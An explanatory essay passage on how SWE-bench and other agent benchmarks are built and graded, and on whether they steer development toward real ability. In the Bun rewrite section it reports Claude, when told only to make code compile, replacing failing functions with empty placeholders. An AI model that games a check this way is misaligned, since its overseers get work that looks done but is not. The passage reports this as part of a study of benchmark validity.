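# How software benchmarks such as SWE-bench shape which AI agents get built

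## How an agent benchmark works, with SWE-bench as the example

SWE-bench tests how well AI systems repair software. It consists of 2,294 problems that people reported to twelve open-source Python projects, and a program grades each attempted repair by running the project's own tests. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues first tested language models on it in *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. By February 2026, the top score on the most prominent subset had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and AI companies routinely quoted their results on it when they released a model.

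When a benchmark score is widely quoted, developers have a reason to raise it. Jimenez and colleagues wanted benchmarks to help shape how language models develop, and they published about 19,000 additional pairs of problems and fixes for training. Researchers now disagree about how far tests like SWE-bench determine which abilities receive effort and money, and about whether the result is good. Much of that disagreement depends on exactly how the benchmark gets from bug reports to a percentage score.

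### Agents, scaffolds and scores

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results until it finishes a task. The trained model inside the agent is the base model. The software around it, which supplies the prompts, the tools, the loop and any memory, is the scaffold, sometimes called a harness. In a typical run, the scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available commands. The model replies with a command, such as a search for a function's name, and the scaffold runs it and sends back the output. This repeats until the model submits its work.

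An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, gave the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor with a built-in error checker, and a search tool. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that these tools work better than ordinary shell commands. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a larger effect on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset that is cheaper to run. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in an early scaffold that only retrieved relevant text for it, and 28.3% in a later scaffold called CodeR. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and when two models run in different scaffolds, the gap between their scores may come from the scaffolds. The SWE-bench website now addresses this by showing, by default, results for which every model ran in the same small scaffold,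 mini-SWE-agent.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the grader is whatever applies the rule. On SWE-bench, the grader is a program that receives a patch (a file listing the lines to delete from the project's code and the lines to add) and returns a yes if the patch passes all the required tests, or a no if it doesn't. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that get a yes. On a set of 500, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. The score does not include the cost of the run, the readability of the code, or how close a failed patch came to passing.

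The rule doesn't require an agent, either. The 2023 experiments didn't use one. A retrieval program picked out files that shared words with the problem description, and the model wrote its patch from those files. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, describes two families of system that were developed later. In a fixed workflow, the designer prescribes the steps (locate the fault, write a repair, validate it), while an agent chooses its own steps as it goes. Many of the strongest systems combine the two.

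### From pull request to task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues and pull requests on GitHub. An issue is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. When a merged pull request resolves an issue and also adds tests, the issue can serve as the task, the code change as the reference solution, and the tests as the way to grade an agent's solution. Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark by collecting many such cases in three stages.

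The SWE-bench paper describes collecting 93,139 pull requests from twelve of the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023. The selection favored popular projects on the assumption that they have better documentation and tests.

Next they kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one file whose path contained a word like "test". A script detected resolved issues by scanning for phrases such as "fixes #24". These two filters left 11,407 candidates.

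In the last stage, the researchers ran the code. For each release of each project, they worked out by hand which version of Python and which supporting packages it needed. Their program then restored the project to its state just before the fix, installed it, added the new tests and ran them. It then applied the human developers' fix and ran the same tests again. The researchers kept a candidate if everything installed and ran, and if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also threw out candidates whose first run produced certain errors about missing names, since these usually meant that the tests called a function the human developer had created as part of the fix, whose name an outsider could not guess. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty of the original pull requests.

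| Project | What it is | Pull requests collected | With an issue and tests | Final tasks | Share of final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django | web framework | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 37.1% |
| sympy | computer algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 16.8% |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 10.0% |
| sphinx | documentation builder | 4,931 | 645 | 187 | 8.2% |
| matplotlib | plotting | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 8.0% |
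| pytest | testing framework | 5,147 | 750 | 119 | 5.2% |
| xarray | labeled data arrays | 3,416 | 812 | 110 | 4.8% |
| astropy | astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 4.1% |
| pylint | code checker | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 2.5% |
| requests | web requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 1.9% |
| seaborn | statistical graphics | 1,004 | 203 | 22 | 1.0% |
| flask | small web framework | 2,434 | 107 | 11 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | | **93,139** | **11,407** | **2,294** | |

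The filters affected the projects very unevenly. The last stage removed nine in ten of Astropy's candidates but fewer than half of those from the requests library. Django and sympy together supply more than half of the final set, so a system's resolve rate depends heavily on how well it handles one web framework and one algebra package.

### One task in full

Each task is a record with about a dozen fields, including the text of the issue, the exact version of the code to start from, the names of the grading tests, and the code change that the human developers made. That change is the reference solution, called the gold patch. The SWE-bench documentation labels this field with the warning "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

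The record named django__django-11099 concerns usernames. Django includes two validators, small pieces of code that accept or reject the name a new user has chosen, one for plain ASCII characters and one for Unicode. Both compared the name with this pattern, a regular expression:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the text, the part in brackets allows letters, digits, underscores and four punctuation marks, and the `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so the name "joe" followed by an invisible line break would get through. Grosse reported the fault to the Django project in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. He explained the quirk, named the module that held the two validators, and proposed a pattern that began with `\A` and ended with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. He called the change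 trivial.

An agent working on this task receives the title and description of Grosse's report and a complete copy of Django as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the later discussion, the gold patch or the grading tests. It might search for the validators, open the file, change the pattern, try out a name with a line break, and submit. What it has to hand over is a patch. The gold patch makes the same one-line change in both validators:

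```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The developer who wrote it had found that `^` and `\A` behave the same here and so kept the original `^`. An agent that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would also pass, because the tests check only which names the pattern accepts.

To grade the attempt, the program resets Django to the starting version, adds the test changes from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch doesn't apply, even after the program tries to clean up its formatting, the score is zero. The grading tests are hidden from the agent while it works, and they come in two kinds.

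Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, show whether the agent has solved the reported problem. A copy of the task records on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists three for this task. Two of them give each validator a series of good and bad usernames. In Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's test file, the bad ones include "o'connell", "jean marc" with a space, and a name with a newline at the end. The old code accepts the name with the newline, so the test fails. The third test checks the help text for a rule about passwords that resemble personal information, which the gold patch does not change. The list comes from a mechanical comparison of two test logs, so it would include any test whose result differed between the two runs. This test was probably included because of some accident in running the tests or reading the logs.

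Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They catch an agent that fixes the issue but breaks something else. For this task, they include checks that Django's minimum-length rule accepts an eight-character password and rejects a seven-character one, and that another rule rejects all-digit passwords. These tests come from the test files that the original pull request edited, so they could miss damage elsewhere in Django.

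Every test of both kinds must pass. An agent that corrected the ASCII validator and overlooked its Unicode twin would get nothing.

### The size of the tasks, and the 500 of SWE-bench Verified

The username bug is slightly smaller than most SWE-bench tasks. Jimenez and colleagues found that the median task has a 140-word description, a gold patch that changes about 15 lines in a single function, one fail-to-pass test, and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A few very large patches, the largest of which edits 5,888 lines, raise the average to 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. The tasks are difficult partly because those few lines sit in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines.

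Some of the tasks were unfair because nobody had read them one by one. In one, a scikit-learn user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test required the repaired code to issue a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. In 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators organized a screening of the tasks by 93 software developers who knew Python. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI engineers had labeled.

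The developers examined 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly its description left out what a solver needed, and on how likely its fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious defect. The descriptions of 38.3% of the tasks were rated 2 or 3, as were the tests of 61.1%. Altogether OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left roughly 540. To select the final 500, it kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

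With the best scaffold available, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. An easier mix of tasks could explain some of the increase, but OpenAI also found that scores rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. Verified soon replaced the original as the version people report, but in 2026 OpenAI announced that dozens of defective tasks had survived the screening.

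The developers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. According to Brand and Denain, 39% of the tasks in Verified were rated at under fifteen minutes, 52% at fifteen minutes to an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three tasks at more than four hours. Longer tasks have larger gold patches, with an average of 5 changed lines in the first group, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. These estimates may be too low. When the evaluation group METR had engineers carry out six of the repairs, four rated at under fifteen minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. However, six tasks is a very small sample, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects.

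Screening also changed the kind of work the set represents. Django's share rose to nearly half. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and half date from 2020 or before. Brand and Denain attribute the dominance of small fixes to the selection process, because pull requests that come with their own tests are likely to concern isolated bugs, and reviewers who discard every unclear description also discard the vague requests that engineers routinely handle. There is no obvious way to avoid this, because a program can grade a task fairly only if the description states what the solution must do.

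### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

A resolve rate of 80% on Verified means that an agent produced patches that passed the existing tests for 400 old, clearly described problems in twelve Python projects. People generally take it to mean, more broadly, that the agent is good at software engineering. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to ask whether intelligence tests measure intelligence. A test can have low construct validity from the day it appears, with nobody at fault, because its tasks differ from the work people have in mind when they read the score.

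Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. A developer can raise a resolve rate by making a model better at finding faults in unfamiliar code, but also by tuning a scaffold to Django's conventions or by training the model on web pages that happen to contain the gold patches. A reader of the leaderboard cannot tell which of these raised the rate.

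The dispute over agent benchmarks is about three questions. The first is whether the tests influence what developers build, or whether developers would have built the same things anyway and just report the scores afterward. The second is whether the scores mean what they seem to mean, both on SWE-bench and on instruction-following tests, which check whether a model's reply obeys stated demands such as a word limit. The third is whether success on either kind of test is evidence of competence in science, where a researcher must form a hypothesis, test it and give it up when the results contradict it, and where nobody has written hidden tests in advance.

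## The case that public tests focus effort and produce real ability

Many people who build and study AI systems believe that public tests influence what developers make, and largely for the better. A hard test with a published score draws effort to a problem, and that effort produces systems that can do the work. Walden Yan, a co-founder of the company behind the coding agent Devin, credits most of the progress in coding agents to "progress in evals" (evaluations).

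Older coding tests such as HumanEval mostly set self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve, and by 2023 many existing benchmarks had become too easy for models. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that current models would fail but whose solutions a program could still check. Real repositories met both requirements, since finding a fault among hundreds of thousands of lines is hard and running a project's tests is easy. *Language Agents*, a set of slides by SWE-bench co-creator Shunyu Yao, describes a good agent benchmark as practical, because an agent that does well on it can do useful work, and scalable, because tasks and rewards are easy to collect.

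### Why a shared score speeds up research

*Data Science at the Singularity*, by the statistician David Donoho (2023), gives a general account of how such tests produce progress. Donoho credits the rapid advance of machine learning to data that anyone can download, code that anyone can rerun, and challenges, in which competitors receive numerical scores on a public dataset and are ranked on a public leaderboard. When all three are available with almost no effort, a researcher can reproduce a rival's result within minutes, change something, and see whether the score goes up. Donoho calls this condition frictionless reproducibility.

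Shared data, shared code and a common challenge each remove a different obstacle. Without shared data, nobody can compare two results. Without shared code, competitors learn who won but cannot build on the winning method, as often happened in contests with large prizes. Without a challenge, researchers have no agreed task, so they explore the data and report whatever they find interesting. A score reduces each contribution to a single number that others can check, which gives a whole community a reason to care about the same problem. Donoho argues that without these practices, each problem would have attracted far fewer useful contributors, and doubts about individual results would have discouraged those who remained.

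Donoho argues that competing on shared tasks matters more than any particular technique, and his main evidence is historical. From the mid-1980s, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA paid for contests in speech processing and later in recognizing faces and other biometric data. Performance in these fields climbed over several decades with technologies that predate deep learning. Donoho suggests that if a different method had won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image classification, the field might have spent the next decade improving that method instead of neural networks.

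Benjamin Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, agrees about ImageNet and adds that people declared protein folding solved because the AlphaFold system did so well in a competition. Recht, who has worked on machine learning for nearly 25 years, says the field relies so heavily on tests because no proof can guarantee that a program trained on some examples will work on new ones. Researchers instead persuade each other by demonstrating their programs on data that their colleagues agree is difficult. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls the underlying method "one simple trick": developers may do whatever they like with the training data, but they are ranked only on examples held back for testing.

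The historical argument is weaker because fields that adopted challenges also differ from other fields in other ways. For example, a problem with an obvious numerical score may be easier for computers. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, complains that few people in machine learning have tried to find out why the practice works so well.

### How the mechanism worked on SWE-bench

The first SWE-bench experiments show how a score can reveal what is holding systems back. Giving Claude 2 more of the files that the retrieval program had found lowered the share of tasks it solved from 1.96% to 1.22%. That share rose to 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human developers had edited, and to 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines and the surrounding code. These results suggested that irrelevant code was hurting the models' performance and that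 better ways of finding the right code would help. But search was far from the whole problem, since Claude 2 still failed about 94% of the tasks when the search was done for it.

Jimenez and colleagues also hoped that repository repair would give very different approaches "a level playing field". In March 2024 the academic group behind the benchmark released SWE-agent, which scored 12.47%. The best result with retrieved files at the time was 3.79%, by Claude 3 Opus. SWE-agent, a free tool, came within about a point of Devin, a commercial product that scored about 13% the same year. In July 2025, according to the SWE-bench website, the same group's mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with about 100 lines of Python.

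Small teams could compete on scaffolds because the tasks, the grader and many of the scaffolds were public. But the companies behind the highest scores publish neither their base models nor the details of their training, and Recht points out that outsiders learn little even from a model they can download if they don't know what text it was trained on. Donoho calls contests of this kind "proprietary-methods challenges" and doubts that they deliver the full benefit. A winning entry might be a collection of arbitrary adjustments that happened to score well, and nobody outside could tell. His theory therefore fits the early agents of 2024 better than the models that lead the rankings in 2026.

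In reinforcement learning, a model practices a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. Researchers used to need a new method for almost every kind of task, but Yao (2025) argues in *The Second Half* that a single recipe, built on language models that reason, now works for software engineering, creative writing, competition mathematics and operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. If so, a clever method designed for one of these areas adds little, and the important decision is what to apply the recipe to. Yao therefore claims that "evaluation becomes more important than training". This gives whoever designs a popular test considerable influence, whether or not the test is open, because the recipe will probably raise the score on whatever the test measures.

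### The scores from 2023 to 2026

The scores rose quickly. R&D World (2026) collected the 2026 figures that AI companies published when they released their models. SWE-Bench Pro, at the bottom of the table, is a harder test from the data company Scale AI.

| Date | System | Score | Version of the benchmark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with retrieved files | 1.96% | Original, 2,294 tasks | Jimenez and colleagues |
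| March 2024 | SWE-agent | 12.47% | Original | SWE-bench |
| 2024 | Devin | about 13% | Original | Yan |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in the best scaffold available | 33.2% | Verified, 500 tasks | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | 65% | Verified | SWE-bench |
| About August 2025 | Best published result | 74.9% | Verified | OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | Best published result | 80.9% | Verified | OpenAI |
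| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified | R&D World |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% | Pro, 731 public tasks | Scale Labs |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | Pro, public tasks | R&D World |

Scores from different versions of SWE-bench do not form a single trend, because the versions contain different tasks. Devin scored 13% and GPT-4o scored 33.2% a few months later, but most of that increase came from the switch to the screened tasks of Verified, which roughly doubled GPT-4o's own score. The switch to Pro lowered the scores of the best models of 2025 from over 70% to about 23%.

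Even scores on the same version may not be comparable. Developers often leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their machines, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. An agent that solved 75% of 477 tasks would score about 71.5% on the full 500 if it failed all the omitted ones, and about 76% if it solved them all. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean very little.

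Scores rose fastest on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although OpenAI also judges about 30% of those tasks to be broken. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the human solutions average 107 changed lines across four files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench. Where a task description was too vague to be fair, engineers added the missing requirements and kept the task.

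Not all of that rise reflects better models. Scale Labs' later results list GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, at 41.8%, not 23.3%. Scale ran some models with a spending cap and a limit of 50 turns, and others with no cap and up to 250 turns, so looser limits probably explain much of the difference. If they do, up to 18 of the 57 points came from loosening the limits on the same model. Scores also depend on the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives GPT-5.4 a score of 50.5% in a scaffold that offers only a command line and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. In Scale's runs, the same model scored 59.1%. But differences of this size are too small to account for the whole improvement. The best model in Scale's table, Muse Spark 1.1, scores 61.5%, almost 20 points above GPT-5's higher figure.

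A defender of benchmarks can accept most of these complications. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a test to steer development and using it to certify that a finished system is good enough. A developer comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions needs to know only which is better, and a test can show that even if its absolute scores mean little. Developers do use tests this way. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training language models, tells students that every training decision in the course is based on benchmark numbers, from the data mixture to the version that ships. But a test can also steer development in the wrong direction, and whether these benchmarks steered it toward real skill depends on what agents can do outside the test.

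### A rewrite of half a million lines

The best evidence that real ability grew along with the scores comes from projects far larger than any SWE-bench task. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude in May 2026 to translate Bun, a popular set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had had many memory errors of a kind that Rust's compiler catches before a program runs.

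He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and had it write the decisions down as a guide. After a trial on three files, he set it to work on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two more looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. The first complete version didn't compile, and at one stage there were about 16,000 compiler errors, which Claude worked through one part of the program at a time. It then worked on the tests, and two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

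Sumner merged the new version eleven days after starting. It passed every test on every supported platform, and nobody had deleted or skipped any tests. The original had 535,496 lines, and the model's work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which have all been repaired. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in a good result. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

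Sumner did much of this with an early version of Claude Fable 5, which scored 95% on Verified and 80% on Pro. In this case, at least, a model with a very high score could also do very large jobs. The job also used the skills that SWE-bench rewards, such as navigating a large codebase, reading error messages, and changing code until existing tests pass.

The conditions were unusually favorable, however. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the translation didn't affect, so Claude could check its work across the entire project. When a goal was looser, Claude took shortcuts. Told to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders until Sumner changed the instructions. The tests also missed some faults. For example, one piece of code was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of finished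 releases, so a feature worked in testing but broke for users. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests that AI may now be able to complete some software tasks that take people weeks, especially tasks with very precise specifications. The Bun rewrite was such a task, but much of software engineering lacks specifications that precise.

### Yao's utility problem

Yao himself raised a broader doubt in 2025. AI systems had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on bar exams, he wrote, yet the economy had hardly changed. He called this the utility problem and considered it the most important problem in AI. He attributed it to basic differences between test conditions and real ones. On a benchmark, an agent usually works alone until it finishes, whereas people at work ask questions and receive corrections along the way. Benchmarks also test each task independently.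 An engineer who has repaired ten bugs in Django should find the eleventh easier, but an agent on SWE-bench starts each one with a fresh copy of the code and no memory of the others.

The Bun project looks more like the conditions Yao had in mind. Sumner watched the work and changed the instructions when something went wrong, and the written guide carried decisions from one file to the next. SWE-bench doesn't measure how well an agent works under such supervision or learns from earlier tasks. Yao proposes designing new tests that resemble real work more closely, so he objects to the tests people have chosen, not to using tests to steer development.

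Recht is more skeptical, despite his praise for competitions. He thinks programmers' experience and managers' hopes now determine coding agents' reputations, and that customers will settle the question by what they pay for, without help from any leaderboard.

### What this view predicts

If public tests focus effort and produce real ability, an ability should improve faster once someone publishes a hard, fair test for it, and abilities without such a test should lag. Benchmarks that require agents to ask users what they want, or to work on one codebase for months, should lead to agents that are good at those things. The same should hold for science if someone can build a test that rewards dropping a hypothesis when the evidence contradicts it.

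If public tests produce real ability, gains on one test should also carry over to tasks it doesn't contain. In the R&D World figures, the four Claude models with scores on both Verified and Pro rank in the same order on each. This supports the view only weakly, because one company made all four models and both tests involve the same kind of work. Rising scores with flat performance on newly written tasks would be strong evidence against the view, as would software maintainers routinely rejecting patches that had passed the tests.

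## The case that convenient tests pull effort away from important work

If an ability improves faster once it has a good public test, then the people who write tests partly decide what agents will be good at. Critics of the current benchmarks accept this, but they complain that researchers mostly write tests for tasks that can be described in a paragraph and graded by a program, and that companies then build agents to do well on those tests. Repairing a bug in Django meets both conditions, but running a department meets neither, so it has few tests and, in their view, gets little effort, however valuable the work is.

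Waldek Mastykarz, a specialist in coding agents, describes the second step in Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026). High scores persuade people to adopt a model, so model makers tune their training to the tests the industry watches. Each generation gets better at "benchmark-shaped problems", and customers with other kinds of problems have to find out separately whether the model has improved at those. Mastykarz gives no evidence from inside any model maker. The first step is easier to check, because anyone can see what kinds of work the public tests contain.

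### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) is the most thorough check of this kind. It covers 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Each benchmark requires the system to act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and includes at least some tasks that resemble work. The collection includes SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, along with tests of web navigation, office software, travel planning and scientific data analysis.

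Benchmark designers and labor economists describe work in different terms, so the researchers took a common vocabulary from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. They used it to build two classifications. One sorts work into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and then into occupations and specific tasks. The other sorts it into 41 skills, such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers".

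The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label each benchmark task with every job family and skill that applied, based on the task's instructions. They then added government figures on employment and median pay. Because no job consists of a single skill, such as getting information, they estimated employment for each skill by weighting each occupation's workforce by how important O\*NET rates the skill in that job. A second language model classified each task in an occupation as mainly digital or physical. The distinction matters because software agents can hardly do physical work, so a lack of tests for it would be no surprise.

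Only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks went through this process. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped once further batches added almost no new kinds of work. Most of the large benchmarks contributed about 300 tasks each.

People then checked a sample of GPT-5's choices. The paper's main text describes a check of 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on job families and 89.3% on skills. An appendix describes three graduate students judging 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The accounts differ, but in both, people agreed with about nine in ten of the model's choices. Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media, because of its subject, or to computing, because someone would have to program it.

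### Where the tasks fall

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* gives the underlying counts for three job families, and dividing them by employment shows how far ahead computing came out.

| Job family | Benchmark examples | US employees | Total yearly pay | Examples per million employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | about 1,660 |
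| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | about 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | $1,326 billion | about 60 |

Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment. Physical labor alone doesn't explain the lack of tests in other fields. The team estimates that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3% of the examples, while architecture and engineering are 71% digital and make up 0.7%.

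Some of these figures are inconsistent. The examples total 19,179, presumably because a task that belongs to two job families counts twice. Management's 676 examples would then be 3.5% of the total, not 1.4%. And if 5.2 million people are 7.6% of employment, total employment is only about 68 million, less than half the real number, so the percentage may cover only digital work. Computing would be an even smaller share of all employment. Neither problem changes the ranking. Computing's 8,622 examples are about 45% of the total, which is a lot for one of 23 job families but less than the paper's phrase "overwhelmingly concentrated" suggests.

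The benchmarks' coverage of skills is more lopsided. Most of the effort goes to getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment on the weighted measure. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, working with computers has 6,840 examples, while several interpersonal skills, such as guiding subordinates and developing teams, have none.

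SWE-bench touches three of the 23 job families and seven of the 41 skills. The broadest benchmark in the collection, OpenAI's GDPval, is a set of tasks modeled on professional work, and it touches 11 job families and 24 skills with only 220 tasks. A small test can therefore cover a wide range of work if its designers aim for that.

A second survey, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), found a similar gap. It matched 452 public benchmarks, including question-and-answer tests as well as agent benchmarks, to the same 41 O\*NET activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" had two benchmarks, including the bar exam.

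Even tasks that belong to a neglected field may represent it poorly. In the sample that Wang and colleagues mapped, 27% of tasks needed a single skill, and only 8.5% drew on more than three job families. A manager might spend an afternoon on a budget, a complaint and a hiring decision that all affect one another.

The researchers also examined records of agents' runs. They divided each run into steps, measured complexity by the number of steps, and looked for the point at which success became unreliable. In software, success fell sharply as tasks became more complex, despite all the testing. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so the benchmarks are little guide to how agents would handle longer jobs there. Agents were also weak at coordinating with others, as the critics would expect, since few tests cover it. But they were weak at finding information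 too, which is one of the two most heavily tested skills, so heavy testing evidently doesn't guarantee rapid progress.

### What a count of tasks can prove

Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers have followed "methodological convenience", favoring work with clear instructions and easily checked results. Their data are much stronger evidence of the imbalance than of its cause. Demand could produce the same pattern, since The Decoder notes that software development accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public interface.

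The number of tasks also doesn't measure effort. On the project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, the researchers write that benchmarks drive most progress in agents, but they did not test this assumption in the study. The study contains no figures on what companies spend on training, how many engineers work on each ability, or which scores customers look at.

Task counts can mislead in both directions. Three benchmarks supply about two thirds of the 72,342 tasks, and one of them, a test of online shopping, has 12,251. Sampling removed most of that distortion but introduced another. SWE-bench and the shopping test each contributed only 300 tasks, about 3% of the sample. ColBench, a much less prominent set of machine-written tasks, contributed 860, and the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, contributed nine. If the researchers had weighted each benchmark by the attention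 it receives, software's share might well have been higher.

The classification could also exaggerate computing's share. An agent often does office or scientific work by writing a short program, so GPT-5 could reasonably label a task as computing as well as by its subject. The eight benchmarks the paper classes as software engineering supplied only a quarter of the sample, which means many of the computing examples came from other benchmarks. Human checkers wouldn't have caught this, because both labels are defensible.

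It is also unclear how to distribute test tasks fairly. The number needed to test an ability depends on how varied the work is and how precise the score has to be. Testing the work of eighteen million office workers doesn't necessarily take three and a half times as many questions as testing the work of five million programmers. If tests should follow the value of the work, the researchers' figures on pay are a better guide than headcounts, and by pay, management looks even more neglected.

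The most serious difficulty, which the paper itself raises, is that better programming agents could speed up jobs that no benchmark covers, because people use software in almost every kind of work. If an agent can write a good scheduling program, a hospital administrator might benefit even if no one has tested agents on hospital administration. The paper replies that general programming tests leave out the details of other fields. That is plausible, but a study of test content cannot settle it, because the answer depends on how agents perform in those fields.

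### Earlier objections to popular benchmarks

Researchers made similar complaints before anyone built language-model agents. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticized tests that people treated as measures of a general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world and finds an arbitrary collection of rooms.

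Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, for recognizing objects in pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tests published in 2018. GLUE's designers wanted to measure general language understanding. They asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and narrowed them down partly by practical concerns such as licensing and awkward file formats. They didn't base the selection on a theory of what understanding language involves. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience", and they argue that a whole field can then spend years on whatever happened to be in the sample. In the 1960s, for example, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching through long sequences of moves, because that won games, and to give less attention to other problems and methods.

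Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks that test concrete, well-defined tasks. By that standard SWE-bench improves on GLUE, because repairing reported bugs is a real job. Their objection applies when people treat a SWE-bench score as a measure of more than bug repair.

Once a test becomes popular, researchers may find it hard to stop using it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020, in 26,691 papers on 133 kinds of problem. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median for a research problem was 0.60, close to the figure for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data. After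 allowing for the size and age of each field, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

In most fields, researchers created more datasets than they borrowed from other fields, but used the new ones less. Only 7.5% of image generation papers tested their systems on data designed for that purpose. If agent research works the same way, developers will keep reporting the scores people already recognize, even after someone publishes a good test of management.

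The data end before agents appeared, and concentration was growing more slowly in language research, the field closest to today's agent work. Koch and colleagues also consider some concentration healthy. A shared leaderboard of the kind Donoho praises is useful only if many people compete on it, and that concentration of effort partly explains both the rapid progress he describes and the narrowness his critics dislike.

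### The McNamara fallacy in science

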